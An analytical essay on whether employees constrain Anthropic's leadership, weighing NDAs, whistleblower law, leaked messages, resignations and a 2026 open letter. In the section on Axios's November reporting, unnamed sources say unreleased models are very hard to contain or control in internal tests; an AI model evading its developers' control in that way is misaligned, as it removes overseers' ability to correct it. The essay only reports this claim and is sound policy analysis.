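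NDAs bind about 57 percent of American employees, according to survey evidence cited in *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025). The paper also cites a study of employment contracts that had surfaced in trade-secret lawsuits. Of those contracts, 97 percent covered all information the employer considered confidential, not just trade secrets, though contracts that end up in court may be stricter than average.

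The defence is fairly convincing about motive, since the clauses are more likely to have come from a lawyer's standard form than from a plan to silence safety researchers. But whatever the motive, an outsider who took a former employee's silence as a good sign in 2023 could have been misled. Another reader sensibly suggested that the clauses would be less troubling if a lawyer had added them unprompted and no employee had ever objected, and much more troubling if leaders had kept them after a departing employee asked for their removal. One of Anthropic's critics has since written that at least one employee did object and that the company refused, though this account rests on the critic's word.

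### Whether staff brought about the change

Anthropic made two decisions in mid-2024 that may have had different causes. In June it began removing the terms from its standard agreements. In early July it announced the change and told people who had already signed that they could talk.

By McCandlish's dates, the June change began 15 days after the Vox story and nine days after OpenAI's retreat. Habryka hadn't yet accused Anthropic of anything. The OpenAI scandal is therefore the most likely cause, because it gave every AI company with similar paperwork a strong reason to review it.

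The July announcement was very probably a response to Habryka. As one reader complained, Anthropic did not come forward when the OpenAI story broke, which was the natural time to do so.

Employees could have asked for the June change in private. The only internal request that surfaced in the public argument is one that Anthropic reportedly refused, which suggests that a single departing employee had little leverage. Leaders could also have acted because they expected staff to be angry when they found out. That is quite plausible, since many employees had followed the OpenAI story and some had worked there. But leaders who feared only the headlines, or who sincerely thought the clauses were wrong, as McCandlish wrote, would have made the same change in the same month. The timing is about equally probable whether or not staff mattered (a likelihood ratio close to 1), so it doesn't help distinguish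 these explanations.

The secrecy of the clauses also weakened staff, because employees couldn't resist a practice they didn't know about, and the former colleagues who could have told them had promised not to. Leaders had little reason to expect objections to the clauses until the news about OpenAI made it likely that someone would ask about them.

A leak to Habryka led to the July announcement. The announcement meets the definition of staff constraint if his source was a current employee, but not if the source was no longer on the payroll. Habryka wrote that he deliberately used "employee" for both current and former staff to protect his sources.

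Even if staff caused the whole change, Anthropic gave up very little. Keeping a standard severance clause was probably worth less to leaders than avoiding the harm that even weak staff could do in the earlier game, so weak staff could have won it. The change is therefore almost no evidence of whether staff could stop a training run.

### What employees may say now

What an Anthropic employee can safely disclose depends on the subject and on who is listening.

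| What the employee wants to disclose | To whom | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety criticism based on public facts | Anyone | Anthropic has promised that no non-disparagement clause will prevent it |
| Criticism unrelated to safety | Anyone | A non-disparagement clause could still forbid it |
| What executives and staff said in a private meeting | Press or public | Confidentiality agreements normally forbid it |
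| A breach of California's frontier AI law | State or federal authorities, or managers | State law protects any employee with a contract under California law |
| A catastrophic danger that breaks no law | The same | State law protects only staff who work on such risks |
| A possible breach of securities law | Securities and Exchange Commission | Federal rules forbid the company to obstruct it |

Private meetings matter most for judging whether staff constrain leadership, and the changes since 2024 have barely touched them.

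In version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 8 July 2026, Anthropic commits not to impose non-disparagement obligations that "could impede or discourage" employees, candidates or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns. Any agreement with a non-disparagement clause must leave the signer free to raise safety concerns and to disclose that the clause exists. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025), part of a non-profit group's comparison of AI companies, credits Anthropic with publicly renouncing non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements. The policy is narrower, since it leaves room for clauses about subjects other than safety.

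The section on employee agreements doesn't define what counts as a safety concern. A complaint that executives had cut testing short surely would, but one that they had misled an investor might not. Anthropic could also withdraw the promise by changing the policy. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must then publish the new version, so it would be hard to withdraw the promise quietly.

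California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, has been in force since the start of 2026. Under its whistleblower section, which FindLaw reproduces, a developer may not use a contract to stop covered employees from reporting certain dangers to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager, and may not retaliate against them for doing so. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law's rules for frontier developers, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. According to Counsel Stack's *California § 1107*, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage.

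Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes two limits on whom the law protects. It protects all employees when they report a breach of the law, but only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a catastrophic danger that breaks no rule. It also applies only to employment contracts under California law, so it does not protect staff on the employment contracts outside the United States, some of which had included Anthropic's older non-disparagement terms. An older California rule, summarised by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, protects employees in any industry who report a suspected breach of the law to certain bodies.

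Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report internally. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* explains that the company must send the reporting employee monthly updates on its investigation and share reports with its officers and directors at least quarterly, excluding any whom a report accuses. Anthropic's separate channel for reporting breaches of its scaling policy doesn't cover every kind of misconduct (AI Whistleblower Initiative, 2025).

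These reports go to officials and managers, so the public sees little of them. According to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, California's attorney general must begin publishing annual summaries of whistleblower reports by 1 January 2027. The summaries could show whether employees at AI companies use the channel at all, but they may not show which company a report was about or whether it changed anything there.

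Anthropic's position on such laws has varied. It endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute. But according to The Information, it is also among the AI developers, OpenAI included, that have lobbied against legislation with protections for whistleblowers, on the grounds that trade secrets might get out.

Federal securities rules are stronger in that they directly override confidentiality agreements. Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 21F-17, nobody may impede a person from telling the Commission's staff about a possible breach of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The Information reports that whistleblowers asked the Commission to investigate OpenAI's exit terms. The rule also covers private companies, so it applied to Anthropic before its stock market listing in November 2026. But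 listed companies make regular public disclosures, which gives employees more to report, such as a disclosure they think seriously misdescribes Anthropic's safety practices. The Commission generally keeps a whistleblower's identity confidential, so the public would probably learn of such a report only if it led to a case.

### Why people stay quiet without a gag clause

Beth Barnes signed OpenAI's exit agreement and later founded METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In a reply to the canaries post, she wrote that, as far as she could recall, fear of financial penalties under the non-disparagement clause had never affected her decisions. She thought confidentiality agreements did more to keep people quiet. Criticism based on what someone saw inside a company already breaks the confidentiality agreement, so a non-disparagement clause matters only for criticism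 based on public information.

Barnes also described informal pressure. A company can become less keen to collaborate with a critic, or make life harder for the critic's friends who still work there. Many researchers would also rather be neutral experts than campaigners. None of this would appear in a contract, so even if a company published every agreement it had signed, outsiders would still not know how free its staff felt.

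Daniel Kokotajlo's case shows how much a confidentiality agreement alone can restrict what a former employee says. He left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as AI approached human abilities. According to *OpenAI Exodus*, he gave up equity worth 85 percent of his family's net worth rather than sign the non-disparagement agreement, but he remained under an NDA. He could say he had lost confidence in the company, but he couldn't freely describe the internal events that had changed his mind.

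Companies sometimes enforce these agreements. According to a British member of parliament cited by the Future of Life Institute, Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook director who wrote a critical book about the company, faced a $50,000 fine for each breach of an order Meta had obtained. Meta said in its defence that she had signed the agreement voluntarily. Holstead and colleagues recount that in the 1990s the tobacco company Brown & Williamson used NDAs to sue Jeffrey Wigand, a former employee who was trying to publicise the health risks of cigarettes, and that CBS held back an interview with him.

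The Future of Life Institute found no publicly reported whistleblower or retaliation cases at Anthropic between its summer 2025 assessment and November of that year. It also found none at OpenAI in that period, and none at any time at two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Z.ai. Because these companies differ so much, the lack of known cases is weak evidence that staff at any of them are content or that their leaders listen.

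### What happened when states loosened the agreements

Changes in American state law offer some evidence of how much gag clauses hide. Laws that took effect in California, New Jersey and Illinois between January 2019 and January 2020 stopped employers from using NDAs to conceal unlawful conduct at work. Researchers have compared workers and companies in those states with those in the rest of the country.

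Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, in *Nondisclosure agreements and externalities from silence*, studied reviews that workers post about their employers on Glassdoor. Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) summarises the results, which come from millions of reviews. After laws limiting NDAs passed, average ratings fell by about 6 percent, mostly at companies that already had low ratings, and mentions of harassment rose by 24 percent. Workers wrote about 8 percent more in the field for an employer's drawbacks, but no more in the one for its advantages, and became less likely to hide details of their identity. Negative information increased most in industries where NDAs were most common, which makes it more likely that the laws caused the increase. An earlier draft (2022) had put the fall in ratings at about 5 percent and also found a rise in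 work-related complaints to federal agencies.

Holstead and colleagues counted the business news articles published about companies each quarter from 2018 to 2021, and compared companies headquartered in the three states with those based elsewhere. Coverage of the two groups did not differ significantly before the laws, but afterwards it rose more for companies in the three states. The increase came from articles on legal issues, social responsibility and crime, and negative articles became more common while positive ones did not. Journalists also cited employees as sources more often. Share prices reacted more strongly to the new articles, which suggests investors were learning something they hadn't known.

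Both studies found that after the agreements were loosened, employees shared more bad news and about as much good news as before. If that holds for arguments between staff and leaders, gag clauses hide more of the arguments staff lost than of those they won, making staff seem to win more often than they do.

The Glassdoor figures allow a rough guess at the size of this bias. A 24 percent rise in mentions of harassment means about a fifth had been missing before. If NDAs covered 57 percent of reviewers and the others had always written freely, the missing share among workers under an NDA would be about a third. In the earlier example, the public heard of 3 wins and 1.5 losses. If gag clauses were hiding a third of the losses that would otherwise come out, removing them would raise the visible losses to about 2.3 and lower the apparent success rate from 67 percent to 57 percent. The true rate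 in that example is 25 percent, so most of the distortion would remain.

Anthropic's 2024 change probably had a smaller effect than that on what outsiders know about its decisions. The state laws let workers talk about unlawful conduct, but an argument over when to release a model usually involves nothing unlawful and is confidential. This fits Holstead and colleagues' finding of no change in financial news, since the laws had not freed employees to talk about company finances.

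The rise in non-financial news was also concentrated at companies with many employees, and came entirely from those already getting a lot of press attention. Holstead and colleagues suggest that a large workforce makes it harder for a company to identify who talked. Anthropic gets plenty of press attention, but only a few dozen people may know how its leaders reached a sensitive decision, so the company could quickly narrow down who had spoken to a journalist.

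## Leaked messages and anonymous sources

Some documents and accounts leak from Anthropic despite its confidentiality agreements. To show that staff changed a decision, a leak would ideally contain the leaders' original plan, the employees' objection and what the leaders did afterwards, with dates. The known leaks, the most famous of which is a message from the chief executive to his staff, contain only parts of this sequence.

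### The Slack post about the Pentagon

The Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic to allow military use of Claude for "all lawful purposes" passed at 5:01 pm on Friday 27 February 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo criticizing Trump* (2026). Around the same time, President Trump announced that the government would remove Anthropic from all federal systems, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply chain risk, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal. Within a few hours, Amodei wrote about these events on Anthropic's Slack. His post was 1,600 words long and went to more than 2,000 employees, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as safety theater*.

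*Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff 'gullible'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei called OpenAI's approach "safety theater" and Sam Altman's public statements "straight up lies". Amodei also told staff that the administration disliked Anthropic partly because the company had not given Trump "dictator-style praise". That phrase comes from *Anthropic CEO Memo* (2026), which The Information broadcast on 4 March, the day it published the post in full.

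The next day, Amodei (2026) apologised for the post's tone in *Where things stand with the Department of War*. He wrote that the post did not reflect his "careful or considered views" and called it out of date. He also denied that Anthropic had leaked it or told anyone else to.

Outsiders can use a leaked message like this to compare what leaders tell staff with what they tell the public. On the day of the deadline, an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that the Pentagon's latest wording would let it disregard the safeguards "at will" (*Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex*, 2026). Amodei gave his staff much the same reason, that Anthropic had refused in order to prevent abuses. If he had told them that the real aim was to win customers, outsiders would have learned that the public explanation was incomplete. The match makes it somewhat more likely that the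 stated reason was a real one. It would be stronger evidence if he had written to three colleagues instead of 2,000, because a chief executive also has an image to keep up with his staff, though the insults suggest that he wasn't writing for the press.

But Amodei wrote the post after the decision, to explain it, so it is poor evidence of what employees had told him beforehand or whether he had listened. The same is true of his note to staff in the summer of 2025 about courting investors in the Middle East, which also leaked.

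### Whether staff shaped the Pentagon decision

One sentence in the post mentions staff pressure at OpenAI, not Anthropic. NDTV's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Slams Sam Altman For 'Straight-Up Lies' In Pentagon Deal* quotes Amodei as saying the main reason OpenAI accepted the deal and Anthropic did not was that "they cared about placating employees, and we actually cared about preventing abuses".

Read literally, Amodei's sentence means that he did not refuse the deal to please his staff, and that doing so would have been a bad reason. Anyone at Anthropic who had pressed him about the contract was among his readers and would have noticed if this was false. But an executive who privately feared resignations might well have written the same sentence, since few leaders like to tell employees that they gave in to them. The sentence was also an attack on a rival, and Amodei distanced himself from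 the post within a week. It is slight evidence that staff did not constrain him in this case.

Reporters who covered Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon found investors, rather than staff, pressing the company in private. Mathews (2026) spoke to six investors, some anonymously, for *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*. One fund manager disagreed with the company's position. Another respected its limits on surveillance and weapons but disliked the public argument. Others thought Amodei was right. Mathews also cites reports that Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, one of the company's largest investors, declined to take Anthropic's side when he met Hegseth, and that two investment firms were contacting other investors to look for a solution.

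Any pressure from investors seems to have been mostly towards compromise, so it is unlikely to explain the refusal. Neither Mathews nor Axios reports that Anthropic's employees demanded the refusal, threatened to leave over it or changed its terms. A long Wall Street Journal account of Amodei's feud with Altman, republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima, doesn't report any of this either, though it draws on current and former employees of both companies.

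That silence is only weak evidence that staff didn't matter. Several investors let Mathews name them, whereas an employee who described an internal argument would probably have broken a contract. Employees who expected Amodei to hold firm also had no reason to press him. And if he refused partly because he knew how employees would react if he gave in, there may have been no conversation to leak.

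Amodei's own convictions could easily have been enough to make him refuse the Pentagon's terms, though. One of the investors who spoke anonymously to Mathews remembered a 2023 dinner where Amodei became so upset about the risks of AI that "his body twisted". That investor has a financial reason to present him as sincere, but the scene fits Amodei's later conduct. On the evidence so far, he would probably have refused even if his staff had been indifferent.

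The leak may have affected the dispute more than any objection from staff. Before it, Amodei told an investor conference that the company would try its "very best" to resolve the matter, according to The Information. People familiar with the administration's thinking told Albergotti that the post infuriated officials and encouraged them to carry out their threat. These sources may have overstated its effect, because Hegseth had announced the supply chain label five days earlier, Anthropic received the formal letter on the day the post leaked, and a senior Pentagon official denied that the two sides were negotiating.

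Nobody has publicly identified the leaker. If it was an employee, one member of staff helped push the chief executive into a public apology. That would count as constraint if the employee wanted to embarrass Amodei, but not if they admired the post and forwarded it to a friend.

### Employees' messages in September

The messages leaked in September 2026 were written by employees. Mike Isaac and Kate Conger of The New York Times described the conversations that followed Jacob Coxon's public resignation from Anthropic, in an article that also appeared in Portuguese (Isaac and Conger (2026), in *Apocalipse da IA*). The newspaper had seen messages from an internal group chat, and Egypt Independent's *Anthropic AI researcher Jacob Coxon quits, sparking greater concerns about AI safety* (2026) relays two of them. One employee wrote that Coxon had only said publicly what all of them had already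 been saying. Another was glad that he had taken the discussion out of the group chat.

These messages are better evidence of staff opinion than Amodei's post, because the writers were talking to one another. They suggest that, before the resignation, worry about the company's course was common enough for an employee to treat it as a shared view, and that at least some people felt able to express it at work. But the word "all" came from one person, and colleagues who disagreed with Coxon or found the subject awkward had an obvious reason to stay out of the chat that day. The reporters also chose which messages to quote.

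The messages show very little about how much power employees have over leaders. If employees had been raising the same concerns internally for months, leaders had probably heard them and may have changed several plans in response, or none. Coxon quit, which suggests he thought the internal discussion wasn't enough, but he may have wanted much more than most of his colleagues did.

Egypt Independent also relays accounts that about a dozen employees of OpenAI, Meta and Google gave the newspaper. They described organising through internal channels, encrypted chats and private dinners, and said some people had urged senior executives to pause development so that they could work on it safely. A report of employees making a specific demand of leaders is close to the evidence needed, but these employees worked at Anthropic's competitors, and Egypt Independent does not relay how any executive responded.

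### Axios's sources in November

Some reporters rely on conversations instead of documents. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), published the day after Coxon resigned, reported that its journalists had talked for months with dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI, who sounded more and more frightened. The journalists thought it reckless to ignore people who had seen unreleased models, but they also called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise".

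*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which Axios ran on 24 November, was more specific. It draws on more than two dozen sources "familiar with the internal debates", but most of its claims are about both companies together.

| Company | Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Many employees no longer believe that the strongest internal models can be safely released | Unnamed sources |
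| Both | Unreleased models are far more powerful than the public ones and very hard to contain or control in internal tests | Unnamed sources |
| Both | People are debating whether to keep future models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all | Unnamed sources inside and outside the companies |
| Not specified | Executives have lost touch with how severe the risks are | Several employees of frontier AI companies |
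| Anthropic | It may slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and it delayed pre-training of a recent model to allow for more security | A company spokesperson |
| OpenAI | It has adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases | A company spokesperson |

In Mills's account, neither spokesperson disputed that employees have these fears. Anthropic's spokesperson argued that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, because the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of the model.

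Two dozen sources, though many for a news story, are few for a claim about what employees think. If about a dozen of them worked at Anthropic, they would be 0.6 percent of the 2,000 or more people who received Amodei's post in March. The claim about "many employees" would then rest on what those dozen said about their colleagues. They could easily be right, since someone who follows the busy internal channels can have a fair idea of what hundreds of people think. But if they all follow the same channels and know one another, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among a dozen people who formed their views separately.

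The delay to pre-training (the first and usually largest stage of training a model) comes closest, of anything in the article, to a specific Anthropic decision that staff might have caused. The spokesperson gave security as the reason and didn't name the model or say how long the delay was. Employees may have insisted on the delay, but Amodei may have wanted it himself, since he had published an essay on pacing the development of frontier models and repeated its theme when the company went public. A spokesperson would probably describe the delay the same way in either case.

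Mills also reports that employees who know what releasing these models would involve are afraid that executives will choose profits over safety. This points towards staff having little power over leadership, since people who could reliably block a dangerous release would have less to fear and less reason to call a journalist. But talking to a journalist can also give staff more power. The article appeared five days after Anthropic's shares began trading. An executive who releases one of these models now knows that the press has reported the staff's warnings, and investors and regulators will remember those warnings if something goes wrong. So the article may have improved the sources' chances in the next argument inside the company, even if they had lost this one.

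### Who leaks, and what reporters use

People who have a grievance or want outside pressure are probably more likely to speak anonymously, which skews the record towards staff defeats. Gag clauses seem to have the opposite effect, and nobody knows which effect is larger at Anthropic.

Managers leak too, usually to make themselves or the company look good. Critics of the AI companies suspect something similar of the frightened insiders. According to Axios, they complain that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate how dangerous their products are to raise their valuations and invite rules that favour them. One useful check is whether a leak hurt the people who might have arranged it. By that test, Amodei's denial in March is believable, because the post angered the government he was trying to calm and drew criticism from people who had supported him against the Pentagon. The check is less helpful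 with the November story, which may have frightened some investors and impressed others.

Some leaks may not come from staff. In October 2026 Mowshowitz analysed a leaked draft of an AI bill that Anthropic had written. Companies that draft legislation often show it to allies and officials before it is public, so almost anyone who received a copy could have leaked it. The leak alone doesn't show that Anthropic's employees were in revolt.

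Reporters then choose what to print, and they favor conflict. To Vima's republished article opens with Amodei comparing the lawsuit between Altman and Elon Musk to the struggle between Hitler and Stalin, and calling a political donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, "evil". The same article reports that people inside Anthropic describe its brand strategy as presenting the company as the "healthy alternative" to its rivals. This detail is less dramatic but more useful for studying staff constraint, because it supports the commercial explanation of the company's caution.

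The article also gives a reason to be cautious about stories in which a leader gives way to a researcher. Around 2019, when Amodei was research director at OpenAI, he argued at a staff meeting that Brockman should not join the company's work on language models. One of his reasons was that Alec Radford, the researcher who had laid the groundwork for it, didn't want to work with Brockman. Brockman stayed off the project, but Radford was mortified because he felt that senior executives were using his preferences in their own conflict. An anonymous source could have accurately told a reporter that a researcher's objection had kept an executive out. Leaders who already want something can quote an employee who agrees with them, and a source in the room may not be able to tell whether the employee's objection decided anything.

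### How much never leaks

A leak doesn't show how many messages or meetings there were in total. Heath (2026) gives a partial indication in *Dario's big leak*, where he writes that Amodei frequently sends staff long messages that "almost never leak". Heath could find only two that had, the 2025 note on investors and the post about the Pentagon.

If Amodei wrote one long note a month for five years, which is a rough guess, then two leaked out of 60. If each note had 2,000 readers, the chance that any given reader leaked any given note was about one in 60,000. About one in 6,000 private meetings of ten people would then leak, if those people were as discreet as the average reader. Anthropic was much smaller for most of those years, so the real rate per reader must have been higher, but even at ten times the rate only one meeting in 600 would leak.

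The true figure could be higher still, because people in small meetings know more interesting things and reporters try harder to reach them, though these people also run a greater risk of being identified. Either way, outsiders are much more likely to see an essay sent to the whole staff than the discussion in which somebody talked an executive out of a plan. The two leaked notes contain Amodei's explanations to all staff, but not the arguments that came before them.

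Anonymous accounts have the same problem. Mills gives the number of people who spoke to her, but readers can't know how many declined, or how many would have said that their managers usually listen. An editor would also be unlikely to run a story about researchers who asked for two more weeks of testing and got them.

Accounts of particular decisions sometimes come out years later. The Wall Street Journal's story about Radford concerns events at OpenAI around 2019, and its reporters say many of their details were new in 2026. By then, several people involved had left for a competitor. If Anthropic follows the same pattern, good accounts of how its leaders made the decisions of 2026 may not appear until the early 2030s, and they will come mainly from people who fell out with someone there.

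### What a leak does to the next conversation

Leaks can also make leaders talk less. Albergotti traces Amodei's habit of thinking aloud on Slack to Anthropic's early days, when he trusted a small staff to keep his remarks confidential. Amodei kept the habit after the company grew so large that anything he said could become news. Albergotti thought the Pentagon post was bound to leak. That is hard to reconcile with Heath's count, though a post about that week's biggest news story was surely more likely to leak than most. Albergotti expected Amodei to learn from the episode and hoped it would make him a more calculating chief executive.

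Staff would find it harder to constrain a more calculating chief executive. Employees can object only to plans they know about, and Anthropic's staff have apparently learned of many from unusually frank messages. If Amodei responds to leaks by discussing plans with ten people instead of 2,000, most employees will hear about decisions too late to change them. The few who still know will each have more influence, but he will have chosen who they are.

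Employees may also become more careful. After seeing their own words in a newspaper, they have reason to move difficult conversations from company channels to encrypted chats, as some workers at competing companies had already done by September. Managers who used to notice discontent by reading Slack would then have less warning of what staff will resist. In the earlier game, that makes leaders more likely to misjudge staff, so open fights would become more common even if staff were no stronger than before.

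## Posts, resignations and open letters by named employees

When an employee speaks under her own name, outsiders can check what her job was, how long she held it and what she could have seen. Colleagues can contradict her in public. She may also lose money, friends or future work by speaking, which makes it less likely that she is insincere. But those losses are evidence only of her sincerity, and she can be right about the dangers of AI without knowing much about who gets their way inside Anthropic.

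### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he had worked on pretraining for three years, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and was leaving the industry. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that improves itself.

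In the thread, much of which NDTV reproduces, he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake. People at Anthropic understood the stakes, he wrote, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they thought nobody else would act responsibly. He called this a gamble no private company should take, and thought a temporary ban on making models more capable might be needed to prevent a global race. He also wrote that executives and senior researchers who sound measured in the press express fear in private. He urged researchers at AI companies to call for different conditions.

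The next day he gave an interview to Axios. Mills (2026), in *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, reports that the employee had been at Anthropic for only four months and that his shares would have started to vest two months later. He pointed out that he no longer stood to gain from a higher valuation. He still owned OpenAI shares, so in principle he could profit from harming Anthropic, but he had criticised OpenAI at least as harshly.

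Coxon's lost shares are good evidence that he was sincere. Someone who mainly wanted attention could have waited until November and posted the same thread. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in four sincerely frightened people would leave before their shares vested, but only one in 20 people who were exaggerating would. His timing would then be five times as probable if he was sincere as if he was exaggerating.

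Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He worried that it might in the future, because companies under pressure to race have to cut corners, and he described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China that helped to justify pushing ahead. People rarely volunteer facts that weaken their own case, so his statement that he had seen no compromise is more believable than the same statement from a company spokesperson. But he was a pretraining researcher with four months at the company, and may never have been involved in discussions about whether a model was safe to release. NDTV wrongly reported that he had spent three years at Anthropic, which would make both his alarm and his admission seem much better informed than they were.

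Neither NDTV nor Mills reports that Coxon had opposed a particular decision and lost. He complained that people who understood the danger had accepted the race. If he was right, the main reason staff weren't constraining leaders on the largest question was that most of them weren't trying to, so his complaint is little evidence of what would happen if they did.

### Colleagues who agreed with him

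Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making models behave as intended, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best", but wrote that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. He thought the risk from present models was low.

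Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at the company, posted in a personal capacity that AI developers carry on despite the risk because of commercial incentives and a belief that less responsible rivals would do worse. He added that many staff "desperately want to slow down". Joe Benton, a third safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

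These replies show that some employees felt free to say publicly that their company had no plan for its central problem, even as it prepared to sell shares. In 2025 a new recruit had already published a long post about his reasons for joining. He showed it to Anthropic's communications staff first, and it still said that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. But the chief executive also talks about extinction, so agreeing with him about the danger is fairly safe. Hubinger and Marks did not publicly oppose any of his decisions, which would take more courage.

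Marks also wrote that, in general, the more senior an employee is, the more concerned they are. If that is true at Anthropic, its executives worry at least as much as its researchers and could make many cautious decisions without pressure from staff. Marks's claim seems inconsistent with what unnamed employees told Axios in November, that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are. Both accounts could be right, because an executive can be very frightened of superintelligence and still underestimate what the latest internal tests mean. The accounts may also describe different companies, since Marks was generalising about AI developers and Axios did not say which executives its sources meant.

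### Earlier departures

Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic on 9 February 2026. According to Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, he had worked there since 2023 and had led its Safeguards Research Team since the company formed it in early 2025. His work there included defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. He was much better placed than Coxon to know how leaders treated safety objections, but he revealed less.

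In the letter he shared with colleagues, Sharma wrote that "the world is in peril", but Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) notes that he didn't specify why he was leaving. The closest he came was writing that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". That could refer to executives who overruled researchers, to compromises within his own team, or to himself. Gizmodo quotes a passage in which he attributes the peril to a series of interconnected crises as well as to AI and bioweapons. His confidentiality agreement may have kept him from being more specific, or he may have meant to be this general. Either way, the letter can't count as evidence for or against staff influence.

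Around the same time, at least four senior people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within about a week, some with dramatic public farewells, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that over the longer run Anthropic has largely avoided such public rebukes, and that most have been aimed at OpenAI.

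The small number of angry resignations from Anthropic may mean that its leaders listen, but it may also reflect the options open to people who leave. Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and now works at Anthropic. A disappointed researcher at Anthropic has no obviously more cautious frontier company to move to, so she may stay and keep quiet, or leave the industry, as Coxon did.

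### Why one resignation cost more than another

Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg compares this with 6.1 million for Leike's and about 1 million for Sharma's in its first 48 hours. He attributes much of the difference to timing, because American opinion had turned against data centres during 2026 and the public was ready for bad news about AI. He also cites research on "availability cascades", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience doesn't make him more credible than Sharma.

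The audience matters to Anthropic's leaders, whether or not Coxon was right. Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Losing someone who had been there four months probably didn't set the company's work back much, but it brought a lot of unwelcome attention. Sharma had far more experience but drew about a hundredth of the views.

Leaders therefore can't easily predict how much a particular resignation will hurt them. In the earlier game, they drop a plan when they are sure enough that staff can do serious damage. After September, they had reason to raise their estimate of that risk for every researcher, including those who had no thought of leaving. If they did, staff gained some power without doing anything, but will keep it only as long as the public stays interested.

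### The July 2026 statement

Six weeks before he resigned, Coxon signed the public statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), along with Hubinger and Marks. Employees of frontier AI companies could sign it, and its website eventually listed 1,171 signatories. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They argued that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun people's ability to control the results, and that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone.

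The AI staff wanted a slowdown to be possible in case it was needed. They had not yet asked anyone to slow down, as Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*.

Anthropic's employees were the largest group of signatories. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list that a GitHub user saved on 28 July, has 1,134 signatories, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. If Anthropic's share stayed the same, about 550 of the 1,171 signatories would have been its employees. The total had reached 1,324 by early August, according to Willison.

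Anthropic had more than 2,500 employees that August, so about a fifth of them had signed by the end of the first day. The rest may have disagreed, not yet seen it, or not wanted their employer's name next to theirs. Almost a quarter of all signatories, 267 people, stayed anonymous.

The many staff signatures are a weaker show of strength than they look, because an employee takes little risk in signing something the chief executive has signed. Dario Amodei's name is near the top, as are those of Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann, who are listed as co-founders. Stan reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the statement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had helped to shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

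The request was also addressed to Washington, so it did not require Anthropic's leaders to delay a model or give up any authority. Staff may have persuaded executives to sign, but Amodei had warned about the speed of AI development for years and could easily have signed without their urging. The list is therefore good evidence that staff and leaders agree about what governments should do, but weak evidence of what happens when they disagree.

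Signing may also have strengthened staff indirectly. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that the statement would help establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination. The signatures did something similar within each company. A worried engineer at Anthropic now knows the names of hundreds of colleagues who share her concern, which makes it easier to organise a refusal later. Leaders have seen the same list and can plan for it.

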